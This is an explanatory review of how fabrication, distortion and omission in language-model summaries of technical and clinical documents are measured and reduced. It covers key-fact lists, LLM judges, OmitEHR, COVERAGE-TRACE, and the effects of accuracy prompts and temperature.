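# Reducing omission and distortion in AI summaries of technical work: quotations, citations, fixed forms, independent summaries and question checks

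## Fabrication, distortion and omission in a technical summary

Software that summarizes papers and technical reports now usually relies on a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of writing to continue any text it receives. The summaries are nearly always fluent, but they can add claims that aren't in the source, change what a finding amounts to, or leave out facts that limit it. Proposed remedies include verbatim quotations, a citation for each claim, fixed forms, comparison of several summaries and question-based checks. Many of these start from the sentences the model produced, so they are better suited to catching fabrications than omissions. Each remedy should therefore be judged separately for each type of error.

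### One paper, three summaries

Suppose that a team of programmers is deciding whether to adopt a bug detector, a tool that scans files of code and raises an alert where it finds a likely mistake. The team's only evidence is a paper (an invented one) whose authors report five things:

- The detector found 45 of 50 bugs.
- The authors planted those bugs themselves.
- All the code was Python.
- The detector raised false alarms on 40 of 200 clean files.
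- The authors did not test it on naturally occurring bugs.

Each line is an *atomic claim*, a statement small enough for a reader to judge true or false on its own against the *source*, the document being summarized. For this team, each line is also a *key fact*, an atomic claim in the source that a summary written for a stated purpose should keep.

One model summarizes the paper like this: "The detector found 45 of 50 bugs planted by the authors in Python code and runs in real time." The paper contains nothing about speed, so the ending is a *fabrication*, a claim with no basis in the source. The detector may well run in real time, but the claim is still a fabrication because the team is reading the summary to learn what the paper establishes. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes factuality (agreement with the world) from faithfulness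 (agreement with the source). People write unfaithful summaries too. In *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, Stenzl, Rogers and colleagues (2026) found that 40.6% of the statements in human-written lay summaries of cancer research had no support in the papers' titles and abstracts. The figure was 9.6% for scientific summaries of prostate cancer abstracts by ten models of roughly GPT-4o's generation. The two sets of papers differed, and the most likely reason for the gap is that human writers add background to help lay readers.

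A second model writes, "The detector finds 90% of bugs." This has a basis, since 45 of 50 is 90%, but the sentence now covers every kind of bug in every programming language. It is a *distortion*, a claim that has a basis in the source but changes its strength, scope, certainty or direction. A distortion that makes a finding broader than it is in the source is an *overgeneralization*, which researchers have also measured separately. Other distortions change certainty. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, compared clinicians' notes with transcripts of the same consultations and found "i think you've got a little contusion" turned into a definite diagnosis.

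The third summary is the first one without its ending: "The detector found 45 of 50 bugs planted by the authors in Python code." This is all true, but it leaves out the false alarms and the fact that nobody tried the detector on real bugs. An *omission* is the absence of a key fact from a summary.

Two ratios put numbers on the difference:

precision = supported claims in the summary ÷ all claims in the summary

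fact coverage = key facts kept in the summary ÷ all key facts in the source

A claim is supported when the source is enough to establish it. The third summary makes three claims and the paper supports all three, so its precision is 3/3. It includes three of the five key facts, so its fact coverage is 3/5. The summary with the invented ending has the same coverage but a precision of 3/4. Precision therefore doesn't measure omission. A model can even raise its precision by writing less. A summary that says only "All the code was Python" has a precision of 1/1 and a coverage of 1/5.

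A strict grader might give the claim "The detector finds 90% of bugs" a precision of 0/1 because the paper covers only planted bugs in Python, while a lenient grader who checks only the division might give it 1/1. Precision can therefore miss distortions as well as omissions if the grader compares numbers and ignores scope.

The third summary omits the facts that should decide the matter. Suppose the programmers have 1,000 files, of which 50 contain one bug each. If the detector does as well as it did in the paper, it raises 45 true alerts, plus false alarms on a fifth of the 950 clean files, or 190. Of the 235 alerts, about 19% are real. (Engineers call that share the detector's precision, but from here on the word refers only to a summary's claims.) The 19% figure assumes that real bugs are as easy to find as planted ones. If the detector caught only 25 of the 50, about 12% of its alerts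 would be real. A reader of the third summary can't do either calculation and has no reason to suspect that it's needed.

### When leaving something out is an error

Deleting "planted by the authors" and "in Python code" to produce "The detector finds 90% of bugs" is both an omission and a distortion, because the sentence loses two key facts and now claims more than the paper does. It should be counted as both. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) takes the same approach to answers to questions about scientific papers. It treats correctness and completeness as separate scales, so an answer can be correct but incomplete, or incorrect but complete, and it applies both codes when an answer fails on both. The schema separates them because a wrong claim calls for verification, while a gap calls for better extraction from the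 source.

In most cases, leaving something out of a summary is only an omission if the source still establishes the sentence that remains. Otherwise, it also produces a distortion.

A sentence can pass the test and still mislead readers. In one of Martin-Boyle and colleagues' cases, an expert asked how engineers had characterized a set of microphones before deployment. The model correctly named four measurements (sensitivity, frequency response, harmonic distortion and noise floor) but left out the calibration settings, the equipment and the test environment. The experts thought this would mislead a reader, because the measurements depend on those conditions. The researchers nevertheless decided against a separate "misleading" error category, because the word describes a consequence that many different errors share.

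Omission is the harder problem because a summary is meant to leave things out, and a one-paragraph summary of a thirty-page paper leaves out nearly everything. The third summary is at fault because the team is choosing a tool and needs the facts that summary omits. For a librarian sorting papers by programming language, "All the code was Python" may be the only key fact, and a summary that keeps it would then have full coverage. An omission is an error only relative to a purpose, so fact coverage cannot be calculated until somebody has stated the purpose and listed the key facts.

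Any published omission rate depends on someone's judgment of which details mattered, and models disagree with one another about this, as do human experts. When Fox and colleagues had two models grade the importance of the same clinical details, the models agreed at a kappa of 0.177, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With a written rubric, kappa was 0.662, but that test used a different pair of models and different details, so the rubric may not explain the whole increase. When Stenzl and colleagues asked specialists to rank summaries of the same abstract by relevance without a rubric, their kappa was 0.11.

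Studies also use different names for these errors. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) call an error an inaccuracy if the source contains the correct value and a hallucination if it doesn't, which is close to the distinction between distortion and fabrication. *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation*, which uses the records of newborns in intensive care, divides failures into omissions, unsupported assertions and contradictions. But *Large language models in healthcare*, a review, lists clinically consequential omission as a type of hallucination, so a "hallucination rate" under that scheme can include missing facts. Readers need to check what each rate includes before comparing two of them.

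### Entailment models and LLM judges

Checking summaries by hand is slow, so researchers give much of the work to other models. The usual first step is to split the summary into atomic claims. Otherwise, a grader has to give one verdict on "found 45 of 50 bugs planted by the authors in Python code and runs in real time". The verdict would be "unsupported" because one claim is fabricated, and it would not show that the other three are correct.

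An *entailment model* is trained to judge whether one text, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. It typically classifies the hypothesis as following from the premise, contradicting it, or neither. To check for fabrication, a researcher uses a passage of the paper as the premise and a claim from the summary as the hypothesis. The model should classify both "The detector runs in real time" and "The detector finds 90% of bugs" as neither. The first is a fabrication and the second is an overgeneralization, so the class alone doesn't distinguish the two errors.

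The same model can check for omission if the researcher swaps the texts, using the summary as the premise and a key fact as the hypothesis. For example, "The detector raised false alarms on 40 of 200 clean files" does not follow from the third summary, so the fact is missing. Unlike the check in the other direction, this one requires a list of key facts.

An *LLM judge* is a language model prompted to grade another model's output. In *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026), a study of mental health chatbots, the prompt simply has the judge rate each reply for hallucination and for omission, each on a scale from 1 to 10. In *Evaluating Medical Text Summaries Using Automatic Evaluation Metrics and LLM-as-a-Judge Approach*, LLM judges found the serious shortcomings of medical summaries but often confused or misapplied the grading criteria.

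Stenzl and colleagues used language models to extract the statements from each summary, then had a panel of five of them, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, vote on whether the abstract supported each statement. For comparison, a smaller verifier built on DeBERTa, a model that developers often train for entailment, did the same task. A statement counted as a hallucination when at least three of the five judges rejected it. The panel matched human experts best, with a kappa of 0.67, when the researchers required four of the five to accept a statement. The study measures faithfulness carefully, but its hallucination rate is the share of extracted statements that were rejected, or one minus precision, so omissions do not affect it.

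Asking a judge directly about omissions works badly. Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of clinical notes, each with an intact note and a copy containing a single error, and measured how often a judge gave the flawed copy the lower score. Guessing would yield 0.5. Eight judge designs reached 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an added or altered statement, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was a missing fact. They argue that the question "is anything missing?" gives the model nothing to check. Detection improved, but remained far from complete, when the judge first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) proposes another way to detect omissions and addresses the same difficulty, that an omitted fact leaves no text in the output to verify.

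One reason for caution is that Fox works at Composo, a company that sells evaluation tools. Another is that the notes came from medical consultations. The explanation has nothing to do with medicine, so it is plausible that judges would be just as likely to fail to notice that a paper's summary left out a false-alarm rate, but this is an inference.

### How often models omit, distort and fabricate

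Most counts of these errors in AI summaries come from hospitals. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) describes omission as the most common failure of model-written patient summaries. Fox and colleagues cite three human audits of AI-written notes in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors.

Physicians' complaints follow the same pattern. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, collected written comments from ten physicians in San Diego on 147 patient chart summaries written by the March 2023 version of GPT-4. Two reviewers sorted the comments and counted 46 about missing information and 5 about hallucinated or erroneous information. One physician objected that a summary left out a patient's kidney transplant work-up, although one of the summarized notes listed it. At least one of the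 5 comments on errors concerned a distortion, in which the summary described a heart valve's narrowing as moderate when a cardiology note had graded it severe.

The physicians commented only on what they noticed and could have missed a plausible invention, so nine complaints to one can't be read as a ratio of error rates. The tool could also handle only 8,192 tokens (fragments of words) of input and output together, so some of the missing facts may never have reached the model. The physicians made 27 remarks about technical limits of this kind. Emergency and primary care doctors look for different things in a chart, but the tool used the same fixed prompt for both.

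The gap is smaller in studies where reviewers compared each text with its source. Williams and colleagues had doctors check summaries of 100 emergency visits. In *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), three senior physicians reviewed ward-round records for 256 poisoning cases without knowing who or what had written them.

| Study | Writer | Unit | Inaccuracies | Fabrications | Omissions |
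|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | GPT-3.5-turbo | share of summaries | 36% | 64% | 50% |
| Williams and colleagues | GPT-4 | share of summaries | 10% | 42% | 47% |
| Zhu and colleagues | GPT-5.1 | mean per record | 0.62 | 0.24 | 1.45 |
| Zhu and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | mean per record | 0.68 | 0.26 | 1.62 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Physicians | mean per record | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.68 |

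More of GPT-3.5's summaries contained fabrications than omissions, so omission is not always the more common error. With GPT-4, mainly the rates of fabrication and distortion changed, while the omission rate hardly changed. GPT-4 also wrote much shorter summaries, which may be part of the reason. Its fabrication figure is somewhat inflated, because in 15 instances the model filled in words that the hospital had removed to protect patients' identities. In Zhu and colleagues' records, the newer models fabricated about as often as the physicians did and omitted more than twice as much. Their "fabrications" include statements that contradict the record, some of which are distortions in the sense used above.

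*Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk* reports a counterexample with a fairly capable model, Llama 3.3 70B. The model summarized interview transcripts, and experts found confabulations that affected the scoring in 2.7% of the reports they checked, moderate omissions in 0.8% and minor omissions in 1.0%. Each report covered one domain of symptoms, so there may have been less to omit.

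There is less evidence from technical literature. Martin-Boyle and colleagues worked with scientists, most of them at NASA's Langley Research Center, who asked questions about their own papers to a system built on Mixtral-8x7B, a small open model by current standards. The researchers identified 20 error patterns in 68 answers and grouped them into seven categories. Ten more scientists then reviewed new answers, first commenting freely and then using a checklist. In their free comments, all ten pointed out something incomplete and something incorrect, and eight found that an answer had missed a paper's main point. Only one scientist noticed invented citation details without prompting, but eight did with the checklist. Free comments, which the San Diego study used, may therefore undercount fabrications. They may also overstate how well readers notice gaps, since these scientists had written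 the papers and knew what was missing. The system answered questions using only selected sentences from each paper, so applying the finding to summaries of whole papers is an inference.

In *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal*, Kokkas, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave four models 24 full papers on a virus and breast cancer and compared 75 written answers per model with the combined answers of three experts. GPT-5 had 67 omissions and Gemini 2.5 Pro had 68, and neither had any hallucinations or distortions. Of the smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash had 64 omissions and two hallucinations or distortions, and GPT-5 Nano had 66 omissions and seven hallucinations or distortions. The combined answer is a strict standard, because no single expert had covered everything in it either. Each model also made 51 to 62 points that the papers supported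 but all three experts had left out. Most of the omissions were minor. The more serious ones were in answers about methods and limitations, where the models tended to leave out the same things and often didn't comment on sample size.

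## How omission and distortion are measured

The researchers in the virus study could count omissions only because they had the experts' combined answer to compare with. Without such an answer, a grader has only the paper, which may contain several hundred statements. Most of them don't belong in a one-paragraph summary, so somebody must first decide which ones do.

Fabrications and distortions are easier to locate than omissions because the summary contains a sentence to inspect. But a distorted sentence often matches a passage in the paper on the same subject, so the grader must also compare their scope, strength and certainty. Studies of overgeneralization do this by coding whether each conclusion in the summary is broader than the one in the source.

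### Lists of key facts

Song, Su and colleagues (2024), in *FineSurE*, set out a calculation that later evaluations have reused. A person writes a list of key facts, or a language model does so if nobody is available. GPT-4 then matches each key fact to the summary sentences that convey it and checks every summary sentence for factual errors. Two of the resulting scores are:

completeness = key facts matched ÷ key facts on the list

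faithfulness = summary sentences without an error ÷ all summary sentences

Completeness is another name for fact coverage. In the researchers' example, a three-sentence summary conveys three of four key facts, but only one of its sentences is free of errors, so its completeness is 75% and its faithfulness is 33%. The error check also has separate categories for content that isn't in the source and for errors about who did what and in what circumstances, which roughly correspond to fabrication and distortion.

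A high completeness score is weak evidence of accuracy. *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking* (2026), which uses FineSurE's completeness score, notes that the score does not directly assess faithfulness. Even with a fixed list of key facts, people disagree about which ones a summary contains. For the news summaries that Song and colleagues used to test completeness, three annotators' judgments of which key facts were present had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.66. Alpha measures agreement and is interpreted like kappa.

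Experts are a natural choice to write the list because they know what matters in their field, but they are expensive and, as the virus study showed, they overlook things.

Model-written lists are practical for thousands of documents. In *Preserving What Matters*, Fahimi, Pottanigari and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 extract 20 to 100 facts from each source before it saw any summary, and label each fact as a main point or a supporting detail. They tested eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 445 contracts. An LLM judge gave every model a hallucination score that rounded to a perfect 1.00, and overall completeness ratings of 0.71 to 0.89, but the summaries contained 6% to 20% of the listed facts. A good summary of a contract should drop most of its details, so the low figures aren't failures in themselves, but they show that a completeness rating is a poor guide to what is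 missing. On 6,440 scientific papers, the judge's hallucination scores for five models averaged between 9.99 and 10 out of 10, leaving almost no room for a remedy to improve them.

The trouble with this list is the labels. The researchers' main score for facts is:

score = share of main facts kept × (1 − share of supporting facts kept)

The second factor is meant to discourage clutter. In the researchers' worked example, the source is a page of camera settings. It says that denying camera access does not block Windows Hello, a sign-in feature, and GPT-4.1 labels this exception a supporting fact. One summary keeps two of the four main facts and one of the three supporting facts, the Windows Hello exception, so it scores 2/4 × (1 − 1/3), or 0.33. Without the exception, it would score 0.50. A model could likewise label "The authors planted those bugs themselves" a supporting detail of the bug-detector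 paper, and the score would then reward a summary for omitting it. The researchers have not yet compared the labels with human judgments of importance.

In *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025) consider it practically impossible to draw up a definitive list of the facts an answer should contain. They instead start with all the statements in a chosen set of texts and use a language model to discard those irrelevant to the user's question. One method then checks which of the remaining statements follow from the answer. It also compares the source statements with one another to find duplicates, so an answer with 20 claims and a source with 100 relevant ones require 13,900 comparisons. Another method uses questions about the texts and compares their answers.

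The simplest of Dejl and colleagues' methods gives a model the question, the texts and the answer in one prompt and asks which facts are covered and which are missing. It did surprisingly well, though it was less robust than the others. This seems to conflict with Fox and colleagues' finding that judges do little better than chance when asked directly about omissions, but the tests differed. Dejl and colleagues used texts that contradicted one another and answers that reflected only some of them, so an answer could omit an entire side of a dispute. Fox and colleagues removed a single fact from a clinical note. A lost qualification in a paper's summary is more like the single fact, so we can infer that the poorer result is probably the better guide to technical work.

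### Learning from past summaries: OmitEHR

Hospitals have a large record of what clinicians considered worth including, because clinicians have been summarizing hospital stays for decades. Lin and colleagues used 5,000 internal medicine admissions at one academic medical center to build OmitEHR, which works as follows:

1. For each past admission, a program splits the notes into sentences and retrieves the "brief hospital course", the clinician's narrative of the stay.
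2. GPT-5-mini compares every sentence with that narrative and labels it as directly included, indirectly related or unrelated. About 36% of 2.9 million sentences fell into the first two groups, which count as important.
3. A much smaller model learns to predict these labels from the notes alone.
4. For a new admission, the small model ranks the sentences and keeps the top 100.
5. An LLM judge checks whether the new AI summary covers each of the 100. OmitEHR reports the uncovered ones as possible omissions, in order of rank.

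Only the last step requires a large model during use, and screening a summary costs between $0.03 and $0.13.

To test it, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro summarize 25 admissions that the small model had not trained on. Two board-certified clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked candidates for each summary, along with ten from a comparison pipeline in which GPT-5-mini judged importance instead. The clinicians did not know which pipeline had produced which candidates.

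| Candidates confirmed as meaningful omissions | OmitEHR | GPT-5-mini pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| By at least one clinician | 141 of 250 (56.4%) | 83 of 250 (33.2%) |
| By both clinicians | 71 of 250 (28.4%) | 17 of 250 (6.8%) |
| Mean per summary, at least one clinician | 5.64 | 3.32 |
| Mean per summary, both clinicians | 2.84 | 0.68 |

The gap between the rows measures how much the clinicians disagreed. Their kappa on OmitEHR's candidates was 0.43. Most of the difficulty was in deciding what mattered. When both clinicians rejected a candidate for the same reason, they judged it unimportant in 59 cases and already covered by the summary in only 9.

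The review shows that the summaries had real omissions and that OmitEHR could find some of them. It doesn't show what share OmitEHR found, because nobody read the full records, which averaged about 580 sentences, to list everything that was missing. The share could be modest, since on 750 held-out admissions the top 100 sentences included on average only 52% of those labeled important, and the rest never reached the coverage check. The clinicians also saw no decoys, such as facts the summary already covered, so we can't tell whether they tended to confirm whatever they were shown.

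It is also unclear whether the small model is a better judge of importance than GPT-5-mini. The comparison uses AUROC, which here is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen important sentence above a randomly chosen unimportant one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On GPT-5-mini's own labels, the small model scored 0.828 and GPT-5-mini, judging importance without seeing the clinician's summary, scored 0.806. On 300 sentences labeled by clinicians, GPT-5-mini scored 0.857 and the small model scored 0.820, but the difference was not significant.

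A detector trained on past summaries also learns to overlook what they left out. For technical literature, the obvious training data would be papers paired with their abstracts, which could make the problem worse. If authors tend to leave false-alarm rates and untested conditions out of their abstracts, a model would learn to treat these facts as unimportant. Lin and colleagues tested only hospital records, so this too is an inference.

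### Starting from a reader's needs

A key-fact list can also be based on what a particular reader needs. In *Information Satisfaction*, Cachola, Kriz and colleagues (2026) gave a language model the source and a reader's role, field and question, and asked it to list what that reader would need. Their score, persona recall, is the share of those needs that the summary meets.

They first tested the score on scientific summaries from four collections by rebuilding each summary one sentence at a time, which should raise the score. Its correlation with the number of sentences was 0.45 with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge and 0.09 with the smaller Prometheus 7B. They then recruited 20 people, including researchers and nurses, who asked questions from their own work and chose between AI summaries of relevant abstracts. Persona recall agreed with the participants' choices slightly less often than chance,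 with alphas of −0.087 and −0.150. The other scores tested did little better, with a highest alpha of 0.173.

Readers may prefer a summary for its clarity, and those who haven't read the abstracts can't see what is missing, so the result doesn't prove that persona recall is a bad measure of omission. It does show that a model's guess about what readers need is a poor substitute for asking them, though readers can only ask for what they know to look for. If the programmers choosing a bug detector ask only how many bugs it finds, a list built from their question will leave out false alarms.

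### Changing the source: COVERAGE-TRACE

A person or an entailment model usually reads the summary to check whether it includes a chosen key fact. *COVERAGE-TRACE* instead changes that fact in the source and measures how much less likely the same summary becomes.

A language model assigns a probability to each token that could come next, so it can score an existing text as well as write a new one. For a summary S of T tokens (s₁ to s_T) and a source X, the average log-probability is:

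ℓ(S | X) = (1/T) × Σ log p(sₜ | X, s₁ … sₜ₋₁)

If X′ is the source with one fact replaced, the effect of the replacement is:

Δ = ℓ(S | X) − ℓ(S | X′)

omission score = −Δ, averaged over up to three different replacements

Suppose we change "40 of 200 clean files" in the bug-detector paper to "10 of 200 clean files". A summary that mentions 40 of 200 now fits the paper badly. To use invented values, its average log-probability might fall from −1.20 to −1.50, giving an omission score of −0.30. If a summary leaves out the false alarms, its log-probability might fall only from −1.20 to −1.21, giving a score of −0.01, and this higher score indicates the omission.

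The researchers built 80 matched pairs of summaries from QMSum, a collection of meeting transcripts with human-written summaries. In each pair, one summary covered a chosen fact and the other was a copy edited so that it no longer did. For example, "nearly three quarters of primary schools" became "a large share of primary schools". AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen summary without its fact gets a higher omission score than a randomly chosen summary with its fact. With four small open models, from Falcon-7B to Qwen2.5-14B, the method had an AUROC of 0.764 to 0.825. The best method that used only the text, a DeBERTa entailment model that checked the summary for the fact, reached 0.640.

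Self-consistency checks, which ask a model the same question several times and treat disagreement as a warning, performed close to chance. The researchers' adaptation of ChainPoll, which asked Qwen2.5-14B eight times whether the summary omitted anything, scored 0.552, and their adaptation of SelfCheckGPT scored 0.576. The original methods might do better. ChainPoll's task was also harder, because the model had to find the omission without being told which fact to look for.

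The control tests gave mixed results. When the researchers shuffled the replacements so that they no longer matched the facts, AUROC fell to between 0.533 and 0.553, so the score does depend on the right fact. But it also depends on wording. Replacing "simple" with "straightforward" in one source reversed the order of a pair. When the researchers corrected for this by measuring the effect of harmless paraphrases and subtracting it, AUROC for the single-replacement version fell from between 0.713 and 0.779 to between 0.591 and 0.624, which is no better than the entailment model's 0.640. Most of the method's advantage may therefore come from sensitivity to particular words, and a summarizer that paraphrases heavily could appear to have omitted facts that it kept.

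Many of the edited summaries lost precision rather than a whole fact. An automated audit also found construction defects in 12 of the 80 pairs, although removing them changed the results little. The method can replace the step of looking for a key fact, but somebody still has to choose which facts to test.

### How reliable human labels are

Researchers usually validate automatic checks against human labels, and faithfulness labels often cover a whole summary. By the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, tested whether annotators apply that rule. If a summary has two supported sentences, scored 1 each, and one unsupported sentence, scored 0, the rule gives the summary the lowest score, 0. An annotator who goes by overall impression behaves more like the average, 0.67, and may call the summary faithful.

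Five open models of up to 32 billion parameters judged each sentence in four widely used test collections, two of them drawn from CNN and Daily Mail articles. In two collections, the human labels correlated better with the average sentence score than with the minimum for all five judges. In the other two, this was true for three of the five. Judging mistakes affect the minimum more than the average, so the researchers checked the judges' error rates by hand and found them low enough for the comparison to hold.

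They also looked at summaries that people had labeled faithful although all five judges objected to at least one sentence. These made up 2% to 40% of the "faithful" summaries, depending on the collection. An annotator examined 78 of the disputed sentences and agreed with the judges on 61. The errors included invented content, overstatement and wrong attribution, so the bias hides distortions as well as fabrications. The study did not cover omissions.

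Distortions are probably easier to miss this way than omissions, since a distortion such as "finds 90% of bugs" can appear in an otherwise correct paragraph. Labeling individual sentences reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In a further test, human labels for sentences also behaved like averages over the smaller claims within them, which is a reason to grade atomic claims.

### Length

A longer summary has room for more key facts. If a new prompt raises fact coverage from 3/5 to 5/5 but also doubles the length, the old prompt might have done as well with the same number of words. Longer summaries can also contain more fabrication, because each added claim could be wrong. In *An Empirical Comparison of Text Summarization* (2025), 50-token summaries scored best on an entailment-based test of consistency with the source, while an LLM judge's overall ratings were highest at 150 tokens.

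A word limit makes summaries comparable only if the models obey it. When Fahimi and colleagues asked for 100-word summaries of groups of documents, the judge gave the highest overall rating to the model that broke the limit most often. The limit also distorted the hallucination scores, which were about five points out of ten lower than for summaries of single documents. The researchers attribute this drop to the judge treating omitted details as fabrications.

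A limit on the number of sentences controls length even less tightly. *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization* (2026) compared two summarization methods with the same target number of sentences, from two to five, and one method often produced more words. The paper therefore reports average word counts as well as how often each method met the sentence limit.

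Some scores change with a summary's length even when its content is meant to stay the same. Cachola and colleagues had a model lengthen or shorten summaries without changing their information, and persona recall changed by more than 5% in both cases with both judges. The model may have lost or added a few facts, but either way, a difference in persona recall between summaries of unequal length is hard to interpret.

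### What a convincing test requires

To show that a method reduces omission or distortion, a study should meet the following conditions. The first two concern omission, the third concerns distortion, and the rest apply to both.

1. The researchers state the summary's purpose and fix the key facts from the source before they see any summaries. The model under test should not write the list, since it may overlook the same facts twice.
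2. They look for every key fact in every summary. Confirming a sample of suspected omissions shows that there are some, but not how many the method prevents.
3. They compare each atomic claim with the source for strength, scope, certainty and direction, and count distortions separately from fabrications.
4. They run the same model on the same sources with and without the method, and compare summaries with equal word counts. If they can't equalize length, they report coverage at several lengths for both versions.
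5. The graders don't know which version they are reading, and the study reports how well they agree. An LLM judge first has to find omissions or distortions that the researchers planted, in text of the same kind.
6. The study reports all three errors. A method that deletes every doubtful claim will reduce fabrication, but it may delete the caveats too.

A study of news or clinical notes can satisfy all six, and applying its result to technical papers is still an inference.

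## Asking the model for accuracy and lowering its randomness

With little effort, a user can add a sentence to the prompt asking for accuracy, or lower the setting that controls how random the model's wording is. Neither step requires a second model or a list of key facts, so a more elaborate method is worth using only if it works better. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, tested both remedies on scientific texts, measuring overgeneralization but not fabrications or omissions.

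### Ten models and 4,900 summaries

The researchers collected 200 abstracts, half from medical journals such as *The Lancet* and half from multidisciplinary ones such as *Nature*. Four older models summarized all 200 and six newer ones summarized only the medical half, some of them several times under different conditions, for a total of 4,300 summaries. Another 600 summaries, by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, covered 100 full articles on clinical studies. The researchers also had an expert's summary of each article from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for clinicians.

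They used three main prompts. The simple prompt only asked for a summary. The systematic prompt added "take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step", a phrase that had improved accuracy in earlier research on other tasks. The accuracy prompt included "do not introduce any inaccuracies when summarizing".

Two researchers then coded every source and summary. A text had a "generalized" conclusion if at least one of its result claims was a generic, was in the present tense or recommended an action. A generic is a statement about a whole category with no quantity attached, such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events". The coding therefore detects three shifts between source and summary:

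| Shift | Source | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Quantified or specific to generic | After hip or knee replacement, patients on aspirin had more blood clots within 90 days than patients on enoxaparin | Enoxaparin "is more effective than aspirin" at preventing clots after these operations (LLaMA 3.3 70B) |
| Past to present tense | Caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" premature heartbeats | Coffee "does not significantly increase" them (ChatGPT-3.5) |
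| Description to recommendation | The results support using the Mediterranean diet in patients who already have heart disease | The diet "should be considered" for these patients (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |

A third researcher, who didn't know where the texts came from, coded 100 of them. Agreement was high, with kappas from 0.79 to 0.95, so people can apply the scheme consistently.

### Differences between models

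For all models together, the odds ratio for a generalized conclusion in the summaries compared with the abstracts was 2.0. Odds are the share of cases with an outcome divided by the share without it, so an odds ratio of 2 does not mean twice the probability. For example, LLaMA 3.3 70B had an odds ratio of 39, but the share of medical texts with a generalized conclusion rose less than fivefold, from 20% in the abstracts to 89% in its summaries with the simple prompt.

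For the full articles, the odds ratio for the models' summaries compared with the experts' was 4.85 (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles.

The next table gives the percentage of summaries of the 100 medical abstracts that contained a generalized conclusion. Of the abstracts themselves, 20% contained one.

| Model | Simple prompt | Systematic prompt | Accuracy prompt |
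|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 37% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | | |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51% | | |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 76% | 93% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 68% | 87% |
| Claude 2 | 19% | | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 39% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | | |

The Claude models had the lowest rates overall, and none differed significantly from the abstracts, but that doesn't mean their summaries were faithful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet added a generalized conclusion to 22 of the 80 medical abstracts that had none. Its rate of 40% is almost identical to ChatGPT-4.5's 41%, yet Peters and Chin-Yee count only ChatGPT-4.5 as significantly different (p = 0.047, against 0.064 for Claude). Neither result is significant at the corrected threshold of 0.025 that they set for this analysis.

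A total can also hide errors that cancel out. Of the 200 abstracts, 108 had a generalized conclusion, as did 105 of Claude 2's summaries. But Claude 2 had broadened the conclusions of 10 abstracts and narrowed those of 13, and narrowing a finding also distorts it.

### The accuracy prompt

Asking for accuracy made summaries more likely, on average, to have a generalized conclusion. The odds were about 1.9 times those with the simple prompt (regression coefficient 0.640; 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio 1.11 to 3.26). If half of the summaries had a generalized conclusion with the simple prompt, that ratio would raise the share to about 66%.

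The effects behind the average varied widely by model. In the medical abstracts, the accuracy prompt raised DeepSeek's rate by 41 percentage points and GPT-4 Turbo's by 6, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell by 7. The systematic prompt had no significant effect overall, but DeepSeek's rate rose by 22 points and LLaMA 3.3's fell by 13. A prompt that helps one model may not help another.

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the accuracy prompt may have backfired, much as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one, but they stress that this is untested. Summary length might also explain the result. A summary counts as generalized if it contains even one generalized claim, and the regression doesn't adjust for length. If the accuracy prompt led to longer summaries, each one had more chances to include such a claim. Measuring generalized claims as a share of all result claims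 would help to settle the question. Until then, it is safer to conclude that a general request for accuracy doesn't reliably prevent overgeneralization.

### Temperature

A model gives every possible next token a score, z. The software converts these scores into probabilities and draws a token at random according to them. *Temperature*, T, controls the conversion:

p(token i) = exp(zᵢ/T) ÷ Σ exp(zⱼ/T)

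Suppose the only candidates are "found" and "finds", and "found" has a probability of 70% at a temperature of 1. Its probability rises to 77% at a temperature of 0.7 and approaches 100% as the temperature approaches 0. At 0, the software normally picks the most probable token.

A temperature of 0 reduced the odds of a generalized conclusion by 76% compared with a temperature of 0.7. The standard error implies a range of roughly 50% to 88%. If half of the summaries had a generalized conclusion at 0.7, about 19% would at 0. The effect remained significant when the researchers distinguished between individual models.

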